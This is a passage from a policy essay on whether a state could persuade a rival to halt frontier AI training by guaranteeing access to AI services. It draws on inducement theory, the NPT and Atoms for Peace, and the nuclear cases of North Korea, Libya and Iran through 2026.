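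Research on past cases is moderately encouraging. Pauly reports that scholars generally find inducements improve the prospects of diplomacy, even though they can invite exploitation or make a coercer look irresolute. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Positive Inducements in International Statecraft* reviews case studies and other research, and concludes that incentives and sanctions work better together than either does alone. But many inducements have failed. *The trouble with carrots* (Drezner 1999) lists offers that targets turned down, including aid to North Vietnam for halting its war and aid to Pakistan for not testing nuclear weapons. *Identifying Positive Sanctions* (2024) points out that scholars have studied inducements much less than punishments. None of the evidence concerns a benefit as central to a country's future as advanced AI might be.

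### The cost of keeping a promise

If a state has to carry out a punishment, its threat has failed. Baldwin (1971), in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, notes that a state gives a reward when its promise has worked. The state therefore bears the expense of a promise when it succeeds, rather than when it fails, as with a threat.

This makes promises unattractive to a confident government. If A's leaders are sure that B will back down, the threat looks free and the benefit looks unnecessary. Once B has complied, A is paying every year for something it already has. Drezner sees this as a general reason why states so rarely buy concessions from each other. Unless both sides deliver at the same time, one gets what it wanted first and must then decide whether to keep its side of the bargain, and no court can force it to. B might shut down its training clusters within weeks, while A's payments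 would stretch over decades, and a shift in power during that time could undo even an honest promise.

Continuing to supply a benefit also takes more effort than refraining from an attack. Pauly makes a similar comparison between military force and sanctions. A coercer can honour a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but it has to act to lift sanctions already in place. Supplying AI would require A to act every day. It would need new models, working data centres and a legislature willing to keep paying. B could reasonably believe that A would not bomb it and still doubt that A would keep providing the services.

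### Does a benefit reward defiance?

Many politicians would object that A would be rewarding B for causing trouble. Other countries might start dangerous projects in the hope of similar rewards, and B might start another one when it wanted a better deal. In Drezner's more careful version of this worry, a state that expects many future disputes with a rival hesitates to offer it inducements, because each inducement may weaken the state's bargaining position in the next dispute.

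A could reduce the danger by rewarding countries for showing restraint rather than for ending their defiance. It could open the guarantee to every country that keeps to the limit, including those that never came near it, and publish the terms before any crisis. Holding out would then earn B no extra benefit and would risk a strike. A could also deliver the benefit in stages and stop if B broke the limit. Pauly says that exchanging concessions step by step protects both sides against cheating and can build trust.

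That is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. In the example, B loses 50 by complying, while a country with no AI program loses almost nothing. An offer generous enough for B would be very expensive to extend to every country, and a special offer to B would reward it for having built a program worth stopping. A would probably have to pay B extra anyway and rely on the threat to discourage imitators, which is one reason a benefit works better alongside a threat than instead of one.

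### Before, during or after an attack

According to Baldwin, whether something counts as a reward depends on what the target expected beforehand. A $100 bonus disappoints an employee who was counting on $200. He also describes someone who rocks a boat and then offers to stop if the other passenger will row. The offer is attractive only because the boat is already rocking. If A attacked B and then offered to stop, that offer would be attractive for the same reason. B could therefore see the same guarantee of AI services differently depending on when A made it.

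Before any attack, B would compare the guarantee with the future it expected to build for itself. B would be harder to persuade at this stage, because its program would be intact and its hopes high. But it would have no damage to resent, and its government could accept without appearing to give in to an attack. An early offer is also better evidence of A's motives, since A makes it before knowing whether the threat will work. A may be reluctant to offer the guarantee this early, however. Drezner expects states to try coercion on their adversaries first and turn to inducements only if that fails. A might also worry that B would take early generosity for weakness. It could reduce that risk by announcing the threat and the benefit together.

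During an attack, B would be desperate for relief, and A might not have to offer much beyond a ceasefire. But A would have to prove that it could stop. Pauly gives the example of the German commander who threatened to destroy Rotterdam in 1940, then tried to call off the bombers while the city was surrendering. His order arrived too late, and the bombers attacked. A coercer that is winning may also be tempted to ask for more. By Pauly's account, Japan offered concessions in 1941 while American oil sanctions were hurting it, and President Roosevelt twice responded with new conditions. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would never end, and chose war. If A disabled two of B's data centres and then lowered the training limit it had originally demanded, B would have little reason to believe A's promises of free AI.

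After an attack, B has less to give up, because part of its program is gone and it would be surrendering only the chance to rebuild. If a strike cut *L* from 50 to 30, a smaller benefit might be enough. But A would have less reason to provide benefits in return for restraint it had just imposed by force, and B would know this. If A struck after B had complied, few governments would believe another promise from it. If A struck only after B had crossed the announced limit, stopped when it said it would, and then renewed the same offer, B would have some evidence that A meant what it said. An offer first made after the strike would look more like an attempt to buy B's silence.

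This comparison favours making the offer early and leaving it unchanged whatever happens. It relies on reasoning from other kinds of dispute, because nobody has tested the timing of such offers in a conflict over AI.

### Why deniable sabotage cannot openly carry a promise

Pauly excludes purely covert attacks, such as Israel's 2007 strike on Syria, from his study of coercion because they give the target no chance to concede. Deniable sabotage is less clear-cut, because B may be fairly sure that A damaged its training runs, and A may want B to be sure while denying it publicly.

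A can't openly offer to end sabotage that it denies, but it could announce the benefit without mentioning the sabotage. B, facing a run of suspicious accidents, would then have to guess whether accepting the offer would end them. A could explain the connection privately, but a private promise is easier to break. Pauly notes that leaders stake their reputations on public promises. A's legislature might also refuse to fund years of AI services for a rival without knowing what it was buying.

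Even if B accepted, it would struggle to tell whether A was keeping its word. In August 1997 the United States accused Russia of a nuclear test after detecting unusual seismic activity in the Kara Sea. According to Drezner, it maintained the accusation for several months, until outside experts determined that a nuclear blast could not have produced the readings. Computing failures are also ambiguous, because chips overheat, software has bugs and training runs go wrong even without sabotage. After a deal, B might blame A for an ordinary failure and restart its program, or A might continue to sabotage B secretly and blame B's engineers for the failures. Inspectors could help settle such disputes, but A could hardly ask them to confirm that it had stopped sabotage it had never admitted.

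## What did Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty give in return for restraint?

Governments have tried something like a benefit guarantee on a large scale only with civilian nuclear technology. From the 1950s, the United States and other suppliers offered reactors, fuel and training to much of the world. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) turned this practice into a legal exchange for restraint.

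### Eisenhower's offer

By December 1953 the United States had conducted 42 nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union had tested several devices. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, President Dwight Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations General Assembly that knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and especially electricity generation in countries short of power.

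Eisenhower hoped this would speed up research, shrink the stockpiles available for bombs and open a new channel for talks with Moscow. He also wanted people everywhere to see that the great powers put human aspirations ahead of armaments. State A would offer its guarantee for a similar reason.

Eisenhower asked for very little in return. He did not demand that countries receiving nuclear material renounce nuclear weapons, and he recommended the plan partly because it could begin before anyone had agreed on a worldwide system of inspection. Both superpowers would have contributed material while keeping their weapons programs, so Atoms for Peace was never an offer to a rival that had to stop its program.

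In 1954 Congress loosened the secrecy laws, and Washington began signing agreements with individual governments. It helped them acquire small research reactors, supplied enriched uranium to run them and trained their scientists in American laboratories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took longer to set up. According to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, the United Nations approved it in October 1956, and it began work the following year. The agency never became the large fuel store Eisenhower had imagined, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. Its main jobs became technical aid and safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections meant to reveal whether a country has diverted civilian material to weapons.

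American officials expected nuclear aid to bring them influence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) quotes a 1957 report in which the National Security Council said that American pre-eminence in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries readier to accept safeguards. A 1974 government study listed "dependence on external supply" among the ways to keep influence over foreign programs. The Soviet Union used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its clients' programs. The aid could still be valuable and the generosity real, but B's analysts would assume that officials in A also saw the AI benefits as a way to gain influence.

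### What the members of the treaty promised

The NPT came into force in 1970 and sets different rules for the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and for its other members. In Article I, the five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. In Article II, the other members promise not to acquire or build them. Article III requires the other members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and requires every member to export such material to them only under safeguards.

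Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office, recognises the "inalienable right" of all members to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II. Members also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help should do so with the needs of developing countries in mind. But the article sets no quantities, prices or dates, so it would be hard to prove that a supplier had broken it.

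Article V was more specific, but nothing came of it. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours or release underground gas. The nuclear powers promised to share any benefits with the other members cheaply, without charging for the research. But the American program wound down in the 1970s, and the nuclear powers never carried out an explosion for a non-nuclear member. The promise failed because the technology turned out to be a poor idea, not because anyone acted in bad faith. A long guarantee of AI services could fail in the same way if A promised particular models or amounts of computing power that later proved to be of little use.

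In Article VI, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but with no deadline. The world's stockpiles have fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, though all five nuclear-weapon states still have theirs. The other members had to forgo nuclear weapons from the day they joined.

### Does the right to nuclear energy include enrichment?

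Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, bomb material. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, and the plutonium can also be used for either purpose. Governments have argued about this omission for decades. Iran Daily, an Iranian newspaper, stresses that the article explicitly recognises every member's right to research, develop and use nuclear energy. Iran's government relies on the article when claiming a right to enrich. Miller accepts that the right can cover enrichment and reprocessing plants, and cites two critics who call this a "giant loophole". American governments have usually answered that the article names no particular technology, and that a country can lose the article's protection by breaking the pledge against weapons.

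The broad reading fits the words better, since they contain no exception for making fuel. But a right to build an enrichment plant does not oblige anyone to sell one, and the United States has concentrated on restricting sales. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main nuclear exporters to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it. According to Carnegie Endowment (2017), the exporters could not agree, and the Obama administration instead attached conditions to some of its own nuclear cooperation agreements.

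A and B could easily have the same argument. If A guaranteed "access to AI for peaceful purposes", B might later say that this included training a very large model for medical research. A would probably reply that it had promised only the use of its own models. They would need to settle this in the text of the agreement, because by the time the dispute arose, B would have shut down much of its program and be in a weak position to argue.

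### Was technology the price of the treaty?

In the usual account, the non-nuclear states traded restraint for benefits. *At What Cost Perfection?* says they required disarmament and the sharing of peaceful technology in return from the Americans and Soviets, who mainly wanted to stop the spread of weapons. The non-nuclear states would accept discrimination over weapons, but not "double discrimination", which would have extended it to civilian technology.

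The negotiating record partly supports this account. The matching drafts that the two superpowers presented in August 1967 already recognised the right to peaceful nuclear energy, but they placed no firm duty on anyone to supply it. Mexico and other non-nuclear states asked for more. Over the following months the superpowers added the duty to cooperate, the article on peaceful nuclear explosions and the article on disarmament, which suggests that these promises mattered to the non-nuclear states.

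Other scholars think the benefits were a minor part of the treaty. The pledges against spreading weapons came first, and many governments had good reasons to sign even without the benefits. They wanted their neighbours to be under the same limits, or they depended for protection on a superpower they could not easily refuse. Gavin (2015), introducing a discussion of the treaty's origins in *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8*, describes how historians have been reopening these questions with new archival material.

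Another reason to doubt that technology was the treaty's main attraction is that for years countries could buy reactors without joining. According to Miller, the United States did not require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities until 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of the main exporters, did not do so until 1992.

The statistical evidence is thin. A 2007 study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar found that countries with energy needs were likely to sign the NPT and countries facing security threats were not. A 2019 memo published by the Stanton Foundation argues that the finding does not match the history of several countries with advanced nuclear programs. It adds that the result depends heavily on including every state in the world, most of which could not have built a bomb anyway, and that the study does not distinguish signing the treaty from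 ratifying it.

The non-nuclear states probably cared less about gifts of technology than about keeping the freedom to develop their own, which would best explain their complaint about double discrimination. That is a bad sign for A. Its limit would apply to B's civilian research as well as to B's weapons, so A would be asking B to accept what these states had refused.

### How civilian aid helped India build a bomb

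In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement was older than the IAEA's safeguards, and no inspectors checked. India built its own plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and used that plutonium in a device it exploded under the Rajasthan desert in May 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, treats such cases as examples of a "dual-use dilemma", in which civilian aid also lays the foundation for a bomb program.

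India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because both superpowers had been experimenting with such explosions and had promised in Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to share the benefits. Canada had warned that it would not accept this interpretation, and it cut off nuclear cooperation after the test. Nuclear exporters then began the talks that produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

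India had never signed the NPT, so it broke no pledge under the treaty. Canada had supplied the CIRUS reactor without first getting an agreed definition of "peaceful" or a way to check how the reactor was used. India had capable scientists and a strong motive after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and it might well have built a bomb without CIRUS, but the reactor saved it time and money.

### Does civilian aid usually spread weapons?

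Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, looked for the same pattern in a new dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian aid were more likely to start a weapons program and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of aid that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that any civilian nuclear aid can be misused.

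But a government that already wants a bomb has good reasons to sign civilian agreements, which offer both knowledge and cover. Aid would then accompany weapons programs without causing them. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article, and Fuhrmann answered them. Kroenig's own research attributes the danger to a narrower kind of help he calls sensitive assistance, which covers weapons design, weapons-grade material, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. If he is right, suppliers can keep selling ordinary reactors while withholding sensitive assistance.

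The IAEA's technical aid raises the same question, because the agency both inspects nuclear programs and helps develop them. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving aid related to the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Like Kroenig's result, this suggests that the kind of aid matters.

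Miller instead tested whether having a nuclear power industry makes a country more likely to seek the bomb. He compared countries with power reactors to those without, using data on every country in every year from 1954 to 2000.

| Country's power reactors | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons program, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% |
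| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. At those rates, a country with a reactor operating or under construction would have about a 14 percent chance of starting a weapons program over 30 years, against about 6 percent for a country without one. The rates correspond to only about 4 new weapons programs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if power reactors made no difference.

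Miller then ran nine statistical models, some of which controlled for wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries and alliances. In seven of them, countries with power programs were less likely to start weapons programs, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. He concedes that tests on such rare events can miss real effects. Still, most of his estimates were small and negative, which one would not expect if power reactors were a major cause of weapons programs.

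Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann's data includes more than twenty countries that signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors such as CIRUS. Training and research equipment may well help a bomb program, while a large power industry also gives a government something to lose. Miller thinks such an industry attracts foreign intelligence agencies and makes sanctions more damaging, since a country that relies on imported fuel and parts could lose them.

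Aid may even set a weapons program back. Hymans (2011) argues that international civilian cooperation has often "subtly but seriously" hampered developing countries' capacity to build nuclear weapons. For example, the best scientists may use their foreign training and contacts to find better jobs abroad. B would have a similar worry about accepting A's services, since its AI engineers might leave if there was no frontier work at home.

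### Did the benefits buy restraint?

These studies compare countries that received nuclear technology with countries that did not. Knowing whether the technology led to restraint would require knowing what the recipients would have done without it. Miller counts 28 countries that had nuclear power programs at some point up to 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys. Some of these countries also had other reasons for restraint. Japan and West Germany had American protection, and the Soviet Union would not have let East Germany build a bomb.

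The benefits probably helped persuade some governments to sign and made inspections easier to accept because the inspectors came with useful equipment. But the benefits did little to stop governments that badly wanted a bomb. Iraq and Libya joined the treaty and pursued nuclear weapons anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out despite losing civilian trade.

The United States later weakened this incentive. American law barred civilian nuclear cooperation with India because India was outside the treaty and had facilities without safeguards. In 2005 Bush promised to seek an exception. Critics at the Carnegie Endowment (2005) warned that this could have far-reaching consequences for American nonproliferation aims. The exporters made their own exception in 2008, and India kept its weapons. A country that had given up the bomb partly for civilian trade could fairly ask what it had gained that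 India had not. B would ask the same question if A ever supplied its best models to a country that ignored the training limit.

### How A's offer differs

Most countries joined the NPT in peacetime, without anyone threatening to bomb them if they refused. Some members have been attacked since then. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, although Iraq was a member and the reactor was under safeguards. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear program, carrying out what a Belfer Center report calls long-standing threats. But a typical member, such as Mexico or Finland, faced no such coercion, so its willingness to sign is weak evidence about how B would respond.

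The treaty's limits also apply to many countries. A government that renounced nuclear weapons could tell its citizens that its neighbours were doing the same, and nearly every country eventually accepted the same rule. B would find it much more humiliating to accept a limit that A had written for B alone. A could make the rule general, as it could with the guarantee. But if A kept training larger models itself, it would look more like one of the five nuclear powers, and B would probably demand something like Article VI's commitment to negotiate disarmament in return. B would also want a deadline, because the treaty's members have waited more than half a century for disarmament.

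NPT members also kept their own civilian programs. They could train engineers, build reactors and, in practice, sometimes enrich uranium, as Japan, Germany and the Netherlands do today. A member can leave with three months' notice and keep its expertise. B could still train models below A's limit, but it would have to stop the work it expected to bring most of its future growth and rely on A for the results of that work.

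Nuclear power was also never more than a modest part of any member's economy. Members never received the peaceful nuclear explosions promised in Article V, but nobody was noticeably poorer as a result. If A failed to deliver the guaranteed benefits after B had shut down its largest training clusters, B would lose much of the prosperity that had persuaded it to agree.

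## What happened when states under nuclear coercion were offered benefits?

North Korea, Libya and Iran were closer to state B's position than most NPT members were, because the United States offered them benefits while threatening them with sanctions or attack. Libya surrendered its nuclear program and never resumed it. North Korea built a bomb. Iran has fought two wars with Israel and the United States since June 2025, and nobody has settled what will happen to its enriched uranium.

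### North Korea and the two reactors

In 1993 the IAEA suspected that North Korea had extracted more plutonium at its Yongbyon complex than it had admitted, and asked to examine two waste sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded reactor fuel that held enough plutonium for about five bombs. The Clinton administration sought United Nations sanctions and studied a strike on Yongbyon, while North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. The crisis eased in June, when former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework.

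North Korea agreed to freeze its small working reactor, its plant for extracting plutonium and the construction of two much larger reactors, and to dismantle them all later. Inspectors stayed to check that it complied. In return, the United States agreed to arrange two modern power reactors, of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was running, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The United States also promised to ease trade restrictions, move towards diplomatic relations and formally assure North Korea that it would not use nuclear weapons against it.

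President Clinton also wrote to Kim Jong Il, who had just succeeded his father as North Korea's leader. Clinton promised to use the full powers of his office to get the reactors built, and to supply them from the United States if the project failed through no fault of North Korea's. That was about as strong a guarantee as an American president could give alone, but he had to make the second promise subject to congressional approval.

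Less than three weeks later, the Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them thought the deal rewarded blackmail. The administration had to find money for the oil year by year, and shipments often arrived late. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for most of the reactors, but North Korea objected to a South Korean design. It caused further delays when one of its submarines ran aground in the South in 1996 and when it fired a missile over Japan in 1998. The United States left most trade sanctions in place until 2000, and workers poured the first concrete for a reactor building only in August 2002.

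In October 2002 American officials told North Korea they knew it was secretly working on uranium enrichment. They said the North Koreans admitted it, but North Korea later denied having done so. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments and never finished the reactors. Within two months of the shipments stopping, North Korea had expelled the inspectors and begun reopening Yongbyon. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

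Those who blame North Korea for the collapse of the Agreed Framework have good evidence. North Korea bought enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan while it was still receiving American oil, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant. The Agreed Framework dealt mainly with plutonium, but it also committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 agreement with the South that ruled out enrichment. Those who blame Washington point out that the reactors were years late, that the United States never established diplomatic relations, and that President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. North Korea would have had reason to pursue enrichment as a second way to build a bomb whether it doubted it would ever get the reactors or had always meant to cheat. Both explanations could be true, and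 the surviving evidence does not show which mattered more.

The bargain still did much to limit North Korea's plutonium production. For eight years North Korea made no new plutonium at Yongbyon, and the two large reactors, which might have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, decayed beyond repair. The United States spent roughly $400 million, mostly on oil.

A could avoid one of these problems, the delay in delivering benefits. A power reactor takes years to build, whereas B's hospitals could start using A's models on the day B shut down its largest training run. But A's legislature would still have to approve the cost every year, and a different party might win control of the legislature three weeks after the signing.

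### Libya after 2003

Muammar Gaddafi's Libya had bought centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and a bomb design from the same Khan network, but it was still far from having a weapon. The United States had imposed sanctions on Libya since the 1980s, and the United Nations had done so since 1992 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq over its supposed weapons of mass destruction, Libyan envoys approached British intelligence and offered to talk. In October the United States and its allies diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

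Pauly documents assurances that helped persuade Libya. American and British officials showed the Libyans how much they already knew, but also let Gaddafi understand that they wanted him to change his policies and would not try to remove him. They dealt with the two main disputes in turn, first Lockerbie and then weapons. The Security Council lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to compensate the families, while Washington kept its own sanctions until it saw progress on weapons. Libya had therefore already been rewarded for one concession when it made the larger one on weapons.

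In January 2004 American aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents out of Libya. The United States ended most of its trade sanctions that year, and American oil companies returned. In 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Gaddafi had expected more, including military equipment and faster help with civilian nuclear technology. In late 2009 Libya held up its last shipment of highly enriched uranium for about a month while Gaddafi's son complained to American diplomats about the slow rewards.

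In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces attacked them. The Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his army for seven months, and rebels killed him in October. Western governments had led him to believe that disarming would make him safer, and then helped to overthrow him, though they could fairly say that they had never promised to protect him from the consequences of attacking his own people.

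Libya's example frightened the leaders of other states under nuclear coercion. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to prepare the country for invasion, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, cited Libya as proof that Iran had been right to refuse such bargains. The example had this effect even though Gaddafi probably could not have had a bomb by 2011, since many of his centrifuge parts were still in their crates.

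Libya kept its side of the deal and got much of what it had bargained for, so the inducement worked in a narrow sense. The assurance failed because the attack arose from a dispute it didn't cover. Similarly, if A promised never to strike B over AI, B's leaders would still wonder what A might do in a crisis over an island or an uprising once B no longer had its own advanced AI.

### The 2015 deal with Iran

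Iran's opponents revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002. Over the next decade the Security Council imposed sanctions, the United States and the European Union cut deeply into Iran's oil exports, the Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges, and Israel threatened to bomb. For most of that time the main demand was that Iran stop enriching uranium. In 2005 Russia proposed to enrich Iran's uranium on Russian soil, and in 2006 the major powers offered modern reactors and guaranteed fuel. Iran turned both down. Talks progressed only after the United States indicated in 2013 that it could accept a small enrichment program.

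Iran, the United States and five other powers signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent (a bomb usually needs about 90 percent) and accepted thorough inspections. Iran would then have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Most of the limits were due to lapse between eight and 25 years after the signing.

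Sanctions relief for Iran began in January 2016. Its oil exports roughly doubled and its economy grew by more than 10 percent that year. Other benefits came more slowly because large Western banks feared the remaining American sanctions. Iran's national airline, for example, received three of the 100 Airbus jets it ordered.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored the sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected mainly to what the deal left out, such as Iran's missiles, and to the dates when its limits would expire. European governments tried to keep trade going but could not shield their companies from American penalties. Iran waited a year, then exceeded the limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

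In March 2015, while the talks were still under way, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke an agreement that Congress had not approved. Iran accepted the deal anyway, perhaps because it kept its centrifuges and engineers and could resume enriching if sanctions relief stopped.

### The strikes of June 2025

After returning to office, Trump wrote to Khamenei in March 2025 proposing a new agreement within 60 days. The letter reportedly demanded that Iran end all enrichment, dismantle its program and stop supporting armed groups abroad. In return, the United States would lift sanctions and normalise relations. If Iran refused, it would face military action. Talks began in Oman in April. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and scientists. Nine days later American aircraft bombed the main nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz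 and Isfahan.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), the attacks set back the program and halted enrichment, but key materials and technologies survived. On the day of the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites, violating its safeguards agreement. In September, Britain, France and Germany restored the United Nations sanctions that the 2015 deal had removed.

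When talks resumed on 6 February 2026, the United States was moving forces into the region, and its delegation included the admiral who commanded them. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked whether the admiral was there as a threat. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, joked that the admiral "just happened to be in the neighborhood". The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026) attributes this account to American officials who briefed reporters after the war began.

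The same officials wanted Iran to hand over its highly enriched uranium and close the three bombed sites for good. They also wanted it to end its missile program and its support for armed groups, though the Americans left these to separate talks with Iran's neighbours. Witkoff told a private meeting that the limits would never lapse and that the Iranians would have to "behave" for the rest of their lives, according to Axios' *Witkoff says any Iran nuclear deal should last indefinitely*. Other American officials said Trump might accept "token" enrichment if Iran could prove that it would not lead to a bomb.

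According to the American account, Araghchi said at the second meeting that Iran would never let the United States achieve by diplomacy what it had failed to achieve by force. The Americans thought he had revealed something he hadn't meant to. He may have meant only that a government finds it harder to accept a state's terms after surviving that state's bombing, as B's government would too.

### The offer of free fuel

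At the third meeting, in Geneva on 26 February, Iran presented a written proposal to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it, to as much as 20 percent, on a scale that matched a ten-year plan for research reactors. Iran would keep no stockpile of enriched gas, the form used for further enrichment, and would accept broad inspections. Araghchi later said that Iran had also offered to dilute its 60 percent uranium.

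Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, replied with an offer very close to a benefit guarantee. The United States would give Iran free fuel for its research reactors if Iran gave up enrichment. Accounts differ on whether the fuel would have come for ten years or for good. If the limits were permanent and the fuel lasted only ten years, Iran would afterwards have had neither free fuel nor the ability to enrich its own. Iran refused. By Witkoff's account, the Iranians called free fuel "an assault on our dignity" and insisted on their right to enrich.

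American officials described the offer of free fuel as a test. They reasoned that if Iran wanted only medical isotopes and research, the fuel would meet all its needs, so refusing it showed that Iran wanted enrichment for something else. One official said the Iranians had "twisted themselves into pretzels" to explain why enrichment was a matter of national pride. The Americans were also suspicious because, they said, Iran's proposal would have let it make more than seven times the uranium its medical work needed, and because uranium enriched to 60 percent is hard to explain as reactor fuel.

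Kelsey Davenport, who directs nonproliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, disputes what the refusal showed. In *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (2026), she says it should have surprised nobody. Iran had long treated enrichment as a matter of sovereignty and a right under Article IV of the NPT. It had little reason to trust the supplier, since Trump had left the 2015 deal while Iran was complying and had bombed Iran in June 2025 during talks. Iran also resented never receiving fuel from a French enrichment plant it had invested in during the 1970s.

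Davenport's practical objection is just as serious. The offer may have been sincere, but Witkoff could not have delivered it on his own authority. American law would have required a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran before any fuel could leave the United States, and Congress could have blocked that agreement. Fuelling a reactor in Iran also raised technical and liability problems. Davenport found no sign that Witkoff had mentioned these obstacles or worked out how to make the promise credible.

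The fuel was also of little use to Iran. The Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States supplied in the 1960s and which makes medical isotopes, burns about 5 to 7 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium a year. By May 2025 Iran had 45.5 kilograms in finished fuel, enough for seven or eight years. Witkoff, whose suspicions centred on this reactor, took the stock as evidence of a secret plan, though the IAEA had listed it in its public reports. Iran wanted to build more research reactors, but Davenport notes that it has often announced reactors that it never built. The United States was therefore asking Iran to give up an industry it had spent decades and endured years of sanctions to keep, in exchange for fuel it would hardly need before the 2030s.

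A made-up calculation shows why the test was weak. Suppose an observer initially thought it equally likely that Iran wanted a route to the bomb and that it wanted only civilian enrichment. A government that wanted the bomb would refuse free fuel 95 percent of the time, while a civilian-minded government that distrusted Washington and was proud of its centrifuges might refuse 80 percent of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability that Iran wanted a route to the bomb only from 50 to 54 percent. If the offer had come from a supplier Iran trusted and had left its pride intact, so that a civilian-minded government would refuse only 20 percent of the time, a refusal would have raised the probability to 83 percent. A could easily make the same mistake if it offered B free use of its models and took a refusal as proof that B wanted AI for war.

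Davenport thinks Iran's proposal was not restrictive enough to prevent the country from building a weapon, and the negotiators had not discussed inspections in detail. But she considers it an opening bid, and Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, saw "substantial progress". The two sides had arranged technical talks for 2 March. Kushner told Trump that they could probably get an improved version of the 2015 deal, but that it would take months. Trump ordered the attack the next afternoon. Davenport thinks he had probably already decided on war, in which case no answer about the fuel would have made much difference.

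### War and the June 2026 memorandum

Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February and killed Khamenei the same day. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April. The United States then blockaded Iran's ports, and on 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum.

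In the memorandum reproduced in Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026), the United States committed to work with regional partners on a plan of at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction and development, not far short of Iran's annual economic output. It also agreed to end all types of sanctions on a schedule to be agreed later. Both governments promised not to attack or threaten each other. Iran repeated that it would never build nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The two governments left future enrichment to a final deal, which they meant to reach within 60 days.

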